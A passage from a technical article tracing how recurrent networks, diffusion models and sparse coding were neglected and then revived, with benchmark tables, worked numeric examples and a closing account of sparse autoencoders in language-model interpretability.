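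Selective copying, in which a network has to reproduce certain tokens and ignore the filler between them, is the test that bears most directly on the removed connections. minGRU scored 37% with one layer, 97% with two and 99.5% with three. Stacking helps because the first layer's output already depends on the past, so the second layer's gates depend on it too. S4 had scored 18% on this task and Mamba 99.8%. On nine sets of recorded behaviour from simulated walking robots, minGRU averaged 78.2 points, against 78.8 for a Mamba-based agent and 76.4 for a transformer-based one. When trained as a language model on Shakespeare letter by letter, minGRU reached a loss of 1.548, and a transformer took more than three times as many steps to reach 1.547.

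These tests were small. They ran on older GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Shakespeare's works are a tiny data set on which the transformer eventually overfitted. None of the tasks required finding one exact detail in a very long document, where a fixed-size memory should do worst. The results support a narrower claim than the title suggests, that the old gates were sound and that training was slow because the gates depended on the previous memory.

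Apart from one activation function, the minGRU is identical to a network that Martin and Cundy proposed in 2018, a year after the transformer. Their network combined gates, which dated from 1997, with the scan, which dated from 1990. Most of a working modern recurrent layer was therefore already available when work on recurrent models slowed. For several years few groups had a strong reason to use the combination, because texts were short enough for attention to run with a manageable amount of compute.

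### A controlled comparison

Longer texts gave researchers a reason to return to recurrent and state-space models. Software agents now work through hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task, and attention requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, which becomes a heavy burden at that scale. But the first wave of interest in Mamba and similar models, around December 2023, faded. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, by a member of the Olmo team, attributes this to difficult implementations, poor software support and results that weakened as the models grew. The designs that lasted were hybrids, which keep some attention layers.

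Most hybrids differ from the transformers they are compared with in data and training as well as design. Merrill and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tried to isolate the effect of design. They started from their own transformer, Olmo 3 7B, in which three quarters of the layers used sliding-window attention, which takes less compute than full attention because it covers only the most recent few thousand tokens. They replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept full attention in every fourth layer, and trained the resulting model, Olmo Hybrid, on 6 trillion tokens. It matched the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens, and its loss on web text after 35% fewer.

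The comparison is close but imperfect. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the hybrid was trained on an improved data mix first made for a larger Olmo model, so some of the gain may come from the data. The recurrent layers also replaced a restricted kind of attention, so the result does not show that recurrence beats full attention layer for layer.

Smaller experiments used the same data for every design. The table gives the average error on maths, code and question-answering tasks, in bits per byte of text, for three of the seven model sizes.

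| Design | 190 million parameters | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet | 0.891 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid, Mamba-2 | 0.921 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.718 |

At the largest size, the models rank in the order of the table's rows, from top to bottom. The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer at all six smaller sizes but fell behind at the largest, so a team that stopped at 760 million parameters would have drawn the wrong conclusion about it. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid's lead over the transformer also shrank, from 0.059 to 0.013, although models of the same nominal size differ somewhat in their true parameter counts. In contrast, Merrill and colleagues fitted a scaling law to a separate loss measure and projected that the hybrid's saving in training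 tokens would rise from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. That projection extends far beyond the data, and the 95% interval for the difference in loss at a budget of 10²² operations still includes zero.

Merrill and colleagues explain the gain by what each kind of layer can compute. A program might swap the values of five variables many times and then use one of them to pick an entry from a long list. A recurrent layer is well suited to tracking the swaps, and attention to picking the entry. In small tests of the combined task, the hybrid stayed almost perfect as the programs grew, while the pure transformer and the pure recurrent network both got worse. The proof that transformers cannot do this task in general relies on an unproven conjecture about complexity classes. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves related limits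 without such a conjecture, for a slightly different design.

The ability to follow swaps may not explain why hybrids learn faster. Without the doubled βₜ, the hybrid fails at long versions of the swapping task, yet at 1 billion parameters it predicts text just as well as the version that has it (0.667 against 0.669).

The advantage also became less clear in the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Olmo Hybrid kept its lead on knowledge, scoring 73.6% on MMLU against the transformer's 69.1%, but it scored 10.1% against 23.5% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Merrill and colleagues suspect that their training data, which they had chosen for the transformer, suited the hybrid less well. Because the software was immature, the settings that kept the hybrid's calculations numerically stable at first cancelled its speed advantage, though later fixes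 recovered much of it.

### Why MiniMax changed course twice

By then, the Chinese company MiniMax had tried a hybrid in production and abandoned it. Its models MiniMax-01 (January 2025) and M1 (June 2025) had seven layers of lightning attention, a form of linear attention, for every layer of ordinary softmax attention, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). Their successor, M2, used full attention in every layer.

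Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining of M2, gave the company's reasons in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun recalls that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, and that the team had confirmed this with small trial models. At larger scale, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. The team then developed metrics for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but had no evidence that the match would hold in still larger models.

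Sun's other reasons concern engineering. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors because the same memory is updated thousands of times, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Services also save money by storing and reusing the processed beginning of a conversation, and a new design has to support this. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but much of that saving depended on software that did not yet exist. Sun considered all these problems solvable. MiniMax also tried sliding-window hybrids for M2, but according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), no efficient variant reliably matched full attention in production.

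M3 brought a second change, to sparse attention, which keeps the softmax but applies it to only part of the text. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide the earlier tokens into blocks of 128. A small scoring network picks 16 blocks for each query, so ordinary attention runs over at most 2,048 tokens. The all-or-nothing choice of blocks stops the gradient, as in mixtures of experts, so the researchers train the scoring network separately to imitate the attention weights.

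In a test with 109 billion parameters, this design used 28.4 times less computation for attention at a length of a million tokens, and generated text 7.6 times faster. Its results were close to those of full attention on most benchmarks, though Lai and colleagues report a gap in retrieval from long texts. The scoring network still compares every pair of positions, so its computation grows quadratically with length, but it needs much less than full attention does. Unlike a recurrent layer, the design discards nothing, so a block that one query skips is still available to the next.

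### How the tests missed the weakness

The benchmarks that MiniMax relied on included MMLU and MATH, a collection of competition problems, whose short questions draw mostly on knowledge in the model's weights. *Who Asks, Who Answers* separates this knowledge from the ability to look things up in the prompt by cutting off a 32-layer Qwen3.5 hybrid after each layer in turn. Scores on knowledge tests rose gradually with depth, but accuracy at finding an entry in a list in the prompt stayed at chance until the remaining layers included one particular attention layer, and then jumped to two thirds of its final value. With 24 layers, the model kept 94% of its retrieval ability but only 47% of its knowledge score. A knowledge test can therefore miss a fault in retrieval almost entirely.

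Average loss hides recurrent models' weakness at repeating earlier text, because gains on other tokens offset it. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3 token by token. The hybrid's lead was largest on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and it almost vanished where the next word completed a phrase that had already appeared in the text. A purely recurrent model with 1 billion parameters did worse than both the hybrid and the transformer on these repeats, although it beat the transformer on meaningful words that had not yet appeared.

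Multi-hop reasoning probably magnifies the problem. It requires several exact lookups in a row, and a design with one attention layer in eight has few places to perform them, so small errors compound. This is an inference, since MiniMax has not published an experiment that isolates the cause. The Olmo results offer some support, because that hybrid also did well on knowledge and poorly on long mathematical reasoning. But Olmo Hybrid used a newer recurrent layer and twice the share of attention layers, and Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 are much larger hybrids that their developers deployed. MiniMax's reversal is evidence against one design at one stage of its software's development, and against the tests used to approve it.

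### What attention layers still supply

The revival of recurrent networks is partial. Most layers in several leading open models are now recurrent, but hardly any leading model is purely recurrent, because such models tend to do poorly on long texts. Merrill and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model, with Olmo Hybrid, which has about as many parameters and training tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and combining details in long texts, Falcon Mamba scored 68% at 4,000 tokens and under 5% at 32,000, where Olmo Hybrid still scored 86%. The two models were also trained differently for long texts, so the figures overstate the effect of recurrence alone.

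Lahoti and colleagues trained their models under matching conditions and found the same pattern. At 1.5 billion parameters, the basic Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% on several standard language tests, and a transformer averaged 55.4%. On one test of extracting facts from documents, Mamba-3 scored 23% and the transformer 58%. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 66%. The team, which includes Mamba's inventors, predicts that linear layers will be used mostly in such hybrids.

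Attention gives a model exact access to any earlier token, including one whose importance only becomes clear later. A recurrent layer has to select what to keep before later tokens show what is needed. Better gates improve that selection, and the parallel scan makes it faster to learn, but a fixed-size memory still limits how much the layer can keep. Recurrent networks fell out of favor after 2017 because they trained slowly and lost detail. Researchers have since solved the slow training, but they rely on the transformer's attention layers for exact recall.

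## Diffusion models, from a 2015 physics idea to image generators

### A chain of small steps

Diffusion models, unlike mixtures of experts and recurrent networks, had almost no following before their years of neglect. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues designed them to avoid an old problem in generative models, which learn a probability distribution over data such as images and then draw new examples from it. A flexible model can give every image x a positive score φ(x), but turning the scores into probabilities means dividing by Z, the sum of the scores over all possible images, which has far too many terms to compute. Simple distributions such as the Gaussian, or bell curve, avoid this problem but cannot describe photographs.

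Their solution came from the physics of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. A forward chain destroys an image x₀ in T small steps:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ εₜ

Here εₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the small number βₜ sets how much of it each step adds. The factor in front of xₜ₋₁ shrinks the old image slightly so that the values do not grow. After enough steps, the image has become pure noise, x_T, which a computer can easily generate.

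A learned reverse chain starts from noise and undoes the steps one at a time. At each step a neural network takes xₜ and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, from which the computer draws xₜ₋₁. A Gaussian is enough because, according to a mathematical result from 1949, the exact reversal of a forward step is also close to Gaussian if the step adds very little noise.

Small steps are easier to learn than the whole distribution. A very noisy image might have started as a truck or a frog, and no single bell curve describes both possibilities well. But the image one noising step earlier differs only slightly from the current one, so the network just has to find the centre and width of a narrow bell curve. Each denoising step also adds some random noise, and over the whole chain this noise can lead to a truck in one run and a frog in the next.

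The exact probability that the model gives to an image would require a sum over every chain that could end in it. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues instead maximised a lower bound:

log p(x₀) ≥ E[log p(x_T) + Σₜ log(p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁))]

In this formula, q is the forward chain, p is the model's reverse chain, and E is an average over forward chains that start from x₀. The two sides are equal if the reverse chain retraces the forward one perfectly. We can rewrite the bound with one main term per step. Each of these terms compares two Gaussians for xₜ₋₁, the model's prediction and the true distribution given both xₜ and the original image. Both have simple formulas, so learning a distribution over images becomes regression, which means fitting a function to known targets.

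### Why few people were interested in 2015

The tests in 2015 covered a two-dimensional spiral, short binary sequences, handwritten digits, textures and CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels wide. Most of the image models used 1,000 steps, so each new picture required 1,000 passes through the network. On artificial images of overlapping circles, the model beat the previous best, with a log-likelihood of 1.489 bits per pixel against 1.244. Another model filled in a missing square in a photograph of bark, continuing a crack that ran into the gap.

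Diffusion's main competitor was the generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, which trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. On handwritten digits, diffusion scored only slightly lower, with an estimated log-likelihood of 317 bits to the GAN's 325, but the difference was obvious in colour photographs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art*, diffusion was far behind GANs because its images looked worse and took much too long to make. Sohl-Dickstein remembers squinting at the first outputs and thinking that a coloured blob looked like a truck. "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting," he told the magazine.

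That lack of interest was reasonable for anyone who wanted good pictures, since a GAN made sharper ones in a single pass. Diffusion's advantage was that it better covered the variety in its training images. A GAN trained on photographs of many animals may end up producing only dogs, whereas the likelihood bound penalises a diffusion model for every kind of training image it leaves out.

### A second route to the same method

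Four years later, also at Stanford, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, avoided the sum Z in another way. Their network learned the gradient ∇ₓ log p(x), called the score, which gives the direction in which a small change makes an image more probable. Since log p(x) = log φ(x) − log Z and Z is the same for every image, Z drops out of the gradient. A procedure called Langevin dynamics then generates an image by repeating a small step along the score and adding a little noise:

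x ← x + (η/2) ∇ₓ log p(x) + √η z

Here η is the step size and z is Gaussian noise. In a blog post also titled *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song recalls that an early version failed even on handwritten digits. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Sampling starts outside that part, where the network had no training data and its estimates of the score are poor.

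Song and Ermon fixed this by adding noise of ten strengths to the training images, which spread them over the empty regions. One network learned the score at all ten strengths. To make an image, they ran 100 steps at each strength, from strongest to weakest, again 1,000 passes in total. For a noisy image x + σε, the training target is −ε/σ, so the network in effect learns the direction that removes the noise.

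On CIFAR-10 this method reached an Inception score of 8.87, a record for models trained without class labels. The Inception score is higher when a standard image classifier recognises the generated pictures confidently and finds many different classes among them. The method did less well on the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. It scored 25.32, while a leading GAN had a lower, and therefore better, score of 21.7.

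"I was not aware of diffusion models at all," Song told Quanta Magazine. An early version of the paper supports this, since its 55 references do not include the 2015 work. Sohl-Dickstein emailed Song after publication to point out how closely the methods were related. According to Song's post, the connection still seemed superficial, because the 2015 method was trained on a likelihood bound and Song's on scores.

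### How Ho, Jain and Abbeel joined the two

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) returned to the 2015 diffusion model. As far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that it could produce high-quality images. They changed what the network predicts, how the loss weights the steps, and the network itself.

Gaussian steps combine into one, so a training program can jump straight to any point in the forward chain:

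xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The signal factor ᾱₜ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t, and ε is a single draw of noise. Ho and colleagues trained the network to predict ε. The prediction ε̂ also gives an estimate of the clean image, x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂)/√ᾱₜ.

For a single pixel with x₀ = 1, a signal factor of 0.5 and noise of 0.4, the noisy value is √0.5 × 1 + √(1 − 0.5) × 0.4 ≈ 0.707 × 1 + 0.707 × 0.4 ≈ 0.99. If the network predicts that the noise was 0.5, the estimate of the original is (0.99 − 0.707 × 0.5)/0.707 ≈ 0.90, which is 0.1 too low because the predicted noise was 0.1 too high.

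The sampler moves the pixel's mean only slightly toward 0.90 in this step. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes each step as estimating x₀ and then drawing a slightly less noisy value consistent with that estimate. With β = 0.005, roughly its value at this point in the 2020 schedule, the mean moves from 0.990 to 0.989. The sampler then adds new noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the network estimates x₀ again.

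When the network predicts noise, the main terms of the 2015 bound become squared errors between the true and predicted noise, each with its own weight. Apart from the weights, this is the loss that Song and Ermon used, because the score of a noisy image is −ε/√(1 − ᾱₜ) on average. The 2015 approach contributed a better sampler. The sampler's step sizes follow from the noise schedule, whereas Song and Ermon set theirs by hand. The forward chain also ends in almost pure noise, which matches the starting point for generation.

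Ho and colleagues then dropped the weights, leaving the average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² over all steps. In their set-up, the original weights emphasized steps with very little noise, so dropping them shifted training toward harder steps. The network was a U-Net, a 2015 design that processes an image at several resolutions and passes fine detail directly from early layers to late ones. Their version also had attention layers at one resolution. They tested the first two changes on CIFAR-10.

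| Network predicts | Loss | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of xₜ₋₁ | Bound, learned variances | 7.28 | 23.69 |
| Mean of xₜ₋₁ | Bound, fixed variances | 8.06 | 13.22 |
| Noise | Bound, fixed variances | 7.67 | 13.51 |
| Mean of xₜ₋₁ | Unweighted | Training unstable | Training unstable |
| Noise | Unweighted | 9.46 | 3.17 |

Neither change helps alone, but together they cut the FID by a factor of four. The second row is close to the 2015 method in a 2020 network, and it beats Song and Ermon's 25.32. General progress in image networks may therefore explain a good part of the improvement. Its exact share is unknown, because the 2015 paper reported no FID and Ho and colleagues did not test the old network.

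The best unlabelled GAN in Ho and colleagues' comparison had an FID of 3.26, so diffusion had caught up on small images. It was still behind on church photographs 256 pixels wide, with an FID of 7.89 against 3.86. It also did poorly on likelihood, the measure the 2015 paper had relied on. The model needed up to 3.75 bits per colour value, compared with 2.80 for the best competitor. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of their model's bits described details too fine to see. Dropping the weights had made likelihood slightly worse and the pictures much better, so likelihood was a poor guide to how well the method could generate images.

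A lack of computing power explains little of the five-year delay for small images. The CIFAR-10 model had 35.7 million parameters and trained in 10.6 hours on hardware similar to eight V100 GPUs, a chip from 2017. At a tenth of that speed, training would have taken four and a half days. Computing power was a bigger constraint for larger images, since the standard model for bedroom photographs 256 pixels wide needed nearly 13 days on the same hardware. The small-image result depended mostly on a good choice of loss, a better network and a researcher willing to work on images. Ho told Quanta Magazine that great-looking samples seemed necessary to get the community's attention.

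### Guidance, compression and text

The next advance was partly a matter of network design. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, improved the architecture by testing its parts separately. They also introduced classifier guidance, which steers generation towards a chosen class such as "malamute". A classifier that can read noisy images estimates the probability of the label y, and its gradient is added to the score:

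∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

Multiplying the last term by a number above 1 makes the images more typical but less varied. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the FID was 4.59 at 256 pixels. Dhariwal and Nichol's model could also match BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, with as few as 25 passes per image, while covering more of the variety in the data.

The 2015 paper already contained the mathematics of guidance. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed how to multiply a trained diffusion model's distribution by any smooth function r(x), by shifting the mean of each reverse step in proportion to the gradient of log r. They used this method to repair images. If r is a classifier's probability for a label, the same method becomes classifier guidance.

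A sceptic could object that following a classifier's gradient is also how one fools a classifier, and FID itself relies on a classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) answered this by removing the classifier. One network learns to predict noise both with the label and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε̂(with label) − w ε̂(without label)

For the pixel above, suppose the network guesses 0.4 with the label and 0.5 without it. With w = 1, the guided guess is 0.3, which gives an estimate of 1.1 for x₀. The guess with the label would give 1.0 and the guess without it 0.9, so guidance doubles the label's effect on the estimate from 0.1 to 0.2. This method needs no separate classifier, but sampling takes two network predictions per step instead of one.

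All these models worked directly on pixels, so computation rose steeply with image size. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses and reconstructs images, then ran diffusion on the compressed version. If the autoencoder shrinks each side of a 512-pixel image eightfold and keeps four numbers per position, the diffusion network handles 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. The autoencoder supplies the fine detail that took up so many of the 2020 model's bits. Rombach and colleagues also added cross-attention layers, which can feed information from a text description into the network at every step.

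Latent diffusion reduced the computing power needed for a given image size, but the move to large images and open-ended text descriptions increased it. Text-to-image systems also depended on language models that could turn a description into numbers the image model could use, which did not exist in 2015. By 2022, DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all used methods derived from the 2020 one.

### Image and video generators since then

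Song and colleagues showed in 2021 that the score-based and diffusion methods are both approximations to one continuous process. This process has a version without random noise, in which every starting point follows a smooth path to an image. Flow matching trains a network directly on such paths, usually straight ones of the form xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where x₀ is the image and ε is noise. The network learns the direction x₀ − ε. If x₀ = 1 and ε = 0.4, the halfway point is 0.7 and the direction is 0.6, so moving in that direction for half a unit of time gives 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, which is x₀.

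The other main approach is autoregression, which generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field has alternated between the two. OpenAI's first DALL·E, in 2021, was autoregressive and needed one pass per image token. By 2022 the field had returned to diffusion, which produced high-quality images with less computation. From 2023 transformers began to replace the U-Net inside diffusion models, as in Stable Diffusion 3. In 2024 researchers reported that a new family of autoregressive models achieved competitive results on 256-pixel ImageNet pictures and generated images faster than earlier diffusion transformers.

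Commercial products use both diffusion and autoregressive models. OpenAI described its 2024 video generator Sora as a diffusion transformer and the image generator it built into GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive. Diffusion and flow matching remain among the dominant methods for pictures and video in 2026, but many companies disclose too little about their newest generators for an exact count by method. Benchmark scores do not reliably show which methods are in use either, since Tselepi and colleagues still find the lowest FIDs on CIFAR-10 and 128-pixel ImageNet images among GANs, which most of the field has moved away from.

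Speed is still diffusion's weak point, as it was in 2015. According to Tselepi and colleagues, generating an image usually takes tens to hundreds of network passes. Many researchers now use distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the result of many steps in a few, or even one. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* points out that this looks odd, because diffusion was supposed to work by splitting the task into easy steps. The second network can use fewer steps because it learns from a model that has already solved the hard problem in small ones.

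### Diffusion for text

Adding a little Gaussian noise to text doesn't work, because no token is only slightly different from "cat". Diffusion language models hide tokens instead. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, describe the usual version, in which each token independently becomes a blank with a probability that rises from 0 to nearly 1 along the forward chain. A transformer learns to predict the original tokens from those that remain. To generate text, the model starts with only blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

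In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on binary sequences of length 20, using random bit flips in place of Gaussian noise. Ho and colleagues later noted that a diffusion process that hides one position at a time in a fixed order is equivalent to an autoregressive model. Ordinary text generation, which produces one token per step, is therefore a special case of diffusion.

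A diffusion model could generate text faster because it can fill many blanks in one pass. It can also use text on both sides of a blank, which suits computer code, where a line may depend on something further down. But tokens chosen in the same pass may not fit together. If a sentence could name either New York or San Francisco, a model that fills in both words at once may write "New Francisco". Maharaj and colleagues report a similar trade-off in generating software tests, where quality can fall as the model generates more tokens per step.

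Comparisons with autoregressive models give mixed results. Maharaj and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which diffusion models with about 7 billion parameters were more accurate and more efficient on six sets of programming tasks, but Google reports lower output quality for DiffusionGemma than for its standard Gemma 4. Neither comparison shows that diffusion can match the strongest language models. There are several commercial systems, including Mercury and Gemini Diffusion, but much of the recent research builds on autoregressive models instead of replacing them. CoDA, a diffusion model for code with 1.7 billion parameters, began as an autoregressive Qwen3 model. Block diffusion combines the two methods by writing blocks of text from left to right and using diffusion within each block.

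## Sparse coding and its return as sparse autoencoders

### A dictionary for natural scenes

Sparse coding began as a theory of how the brain sees. Cells in the first visual area of a mammal's cortex respond to edges, each cell to an edge at one place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether this pattern follows from the statistics of natural images. They described a small patch of a photograph, h, as a sum of dictionary elements dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, and looked for the elements and strengths that minimise

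‖h − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the patch that the sum misses. The second penalizes every active element. S can be the absolute value |zᵢ| or a similar function, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm searched for the best strengths for each patch, then adjusted the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error. It also had to keep the elements from growing, because long elements with tiny strengths could produce the same sum with almost no penalty.

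The training data were patches 16 pixels wide from ten landscape photographs. Nearly all of the 192 learned elements became short edges at particular angles and positions, much like the patterns that the cortical cells respond to most strongly. In a companion paper from the same year, Olshausen and Field showed that principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which patches vary most and has no sparsity penalty, does not produce a full set of such patterns.

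In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) focused on dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions. With such a dictionary, many combinations of overlapping elements add up to the same image patch, and the sparsity penalty favours those with few active elements. Language model researchers later needed dictionaries of this kind.

### How simpler encoders caught up

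In the 2000s, computer vision researchers used sparse coding to turn images into inputs for a classifier. The usual alternative, vector quantization, matched each image patch to the single nearest dictionary element, whereas sparse coding could combine several. In 2009, Yang and colleagues reported that sparse coding raised accuracy from about 64% to 73% on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object.

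In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) paired different methods of learning a dictionary with different methods of using it to encode new patches. A dictionary of patches picked at random from the training images did as well as a carefully trained one. The choice of encoder mattered more, but a good encoder could be as simple as zᵢ = max(0, dᵢ·h − α), where α is a fixed threshold. These methods matched or beat the best results of the time on two standard image collections, although full sparse coding did better when labelled images were scarce.

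*Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) explained that the simple formula worked so well because it amounts to a single step of the search for a sparse code, starting from zero. The rest of the search, the computationally intensive part of sparse coding, was therefore what image recognition could most easily do without.

Deep networks then made a separate dictionary unnecessary, since they learned their own features from labelled pictures. The best entry in the 2010 ImageNet contest averaged six sparse-coding models, and its five best guesses missed the correct label for 28.2% of the pictures. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported an error rate of 17.0% on the same test with a deep network.

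### Three features in two neurons

Sparse coding came back to solve a problem those networks had created. Researchers who want to understand a network would like each neuron to represent one thing, but many neurons respond to several. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this happens because a network can store more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction across many neurons.

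Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features, say Arabic text, computer code and recipes. It can represent them as directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The activation h is the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

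| Features present | Activation h | Direct reading | Sparse coding with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a lone feature exactly, because the feature's dot product with each of the other two directions is −0.5, which the zero threshold removes. When two features occur together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. These errors are tolerable if the features are rare. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 texts out of 10,000.

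The neurons are hard to interpret individually. The first responds to all three features, and the second has a value of 0.87 for code and −0.87 for recipes. The sparse coding search in the last column recovers the right features in the first two cases, at slightly reduced strength because of the penalty. The gain is small with only two neurons, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

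### A familiar design with a new input

Several groups had applied sparse coding to language before the large laboratories took it up. Arora and colleagues argued in 2016 that the vector a program learns for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. They used sparse coding to separate the senses of "tie", such as clothing and sports results, among others. Trifonov and colleagues did similar work on sentences in 2018. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists that work as a precedent. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the layers of BERT, an early transformer. In late 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data in superposition.

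A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, each a single layer:

z = max(0, W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The input h is now a list of activations from inside a language model. The encoder's weights W and offsets b and c produce the strengths z, and the decoder adds up the columns of the dictionary D, weighted by z, to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzᵢ over millions or billions of activations. Apart from the offsets and the requirement that strengths not be negative, this is the 1996 objective with S(z) = |z|. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

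The encoder's single pass is faster than the classical search but less exact. In the toy case, no choice of W, b and c gives a strength of 1 to the features present and 0 to the rest for every input with one or two features. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss the same gap in real dictionaries and warn that closing it would not prove the resulting features are the intended ones.

The penalty also shrinks every strength, as the 0.95 and 0.9 in the table show. A popular alternative, the top-k rule, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey had already trained autoencoders that way in 2013. Gregor and LeCun had trained a network to imitate the sparse coding search in 2010, and the 2012 paper on simple encoders mentioned sparse autoencoders among the existing image methods. Hardly any of the design was new in 2023, and the main change was what people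 used it for.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the method popular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score a feature, they had a language model write a description of it and then predict from the description where the feature would be active in other text. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher than directions from principal component analysis and other standard methods. The researchers also needed to edit fewer features than principal components to change the model's answer on a task about which of two people received something.

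In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and closely examined a dictionary with 4,096 features. A human rater scored samples of features and neurons on how well a single explanation fitted each, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. One feature was active on Arabic script, while the neuron closest to it responded to a mixture of languages. But when they replaced the original activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept only 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer normally provides.

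In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on its middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and these explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the team set this feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

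About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active. The dictionary was also incomplete, with individual features for only around 60% of London boroughs, although the model could name them all. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the top-k rule and a better initialisation to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, with only 7% inactive. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as dictionaries and computing budgets grew. But when the reconstruction replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of its computation.

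These results established that the features often make sense to people, but gave less evidence about whether people could use them to do things that were hard to do otherwise. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review of the Claude 3 Sonnet work published the same month, criticized its "cherry-picked proofs of concept" and asked for evidence that the method was competitive at finding and fixing faults.

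### Simple baselines win in 2025

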